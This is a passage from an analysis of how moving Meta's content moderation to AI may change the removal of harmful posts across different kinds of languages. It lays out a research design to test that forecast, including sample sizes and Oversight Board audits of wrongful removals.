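If protection in the small language rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the share of encounters with incitement that get through falls from 95% to 70%, or by about a quarter. This part of the forecast doesn't depend on the war or the hazard, so it is a better prediction to test than the number of people hurt.

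### Data that would test it

The forecast is useful only if it differs from what people would predict without data on accuracy. Here it does:

| Forecast based on | Standardised language | Language with many dialects | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by language | Better | Worse | Better |
| Number of moderators | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Meta's public claims | Better | Better | Better |

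University researchers could test these predictions on real languages by repeating on Facebook what Tonneau and colleagues did on Twitter. This time they would publish the forecast first, use native speakers of the right dialects, and check after 30 days which harmful posts had disappeared. Meta would have to disclose which of those posts it had removed itself and which of the remaining posts it had demoted.

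The researchers should take the first sample now, before Meta hands more of the work to AI, and the second in late 2027. The first sample is already late, since AI had taken over half of the review requests by June 2026. Comparing the two samples will therefore probably understate the full effect of the change.

Smaller changes require larger samples to detect. To detect a fall in the removal rate from 50% to 40%, the researchers would need about 390 harmful posts in each sample. If harmful posts were as common as hateful tweets in Arabic, about 25 per 10,000, native speakers would have to label roughly 156,000 posts per sample. Detecting a rise from 5% to 30% would require only about 35 harmful posts, from a sample of 14,000.

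Measuring wrongful removals requires Meta's help, because outsiders can't draw a random sample of removed posts. The Oversight Board could ask for 400 randomly chosen removals in each language at both dates and pay native speakers to judge them. Multiplying the share of wrongful removals by the total number of removals, then dividing by the number of harmless posts, would give the rate in the forecast table. Meta would also have to report how many decisions AI made in each language, because the forecast would not have been fairly tested if Meta had gone back to human reviewers by 2027.

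The forecast would be wrong about the language with many dialects if removals of harmful posts in that language rose or wrongful removals fell. It would be wrong about the small language if the removal rate stayed near 5%. If protection improved about equally in every language, Meta's claims would have been the better predictor, and considering accuracy by language would not have improved the forecast.
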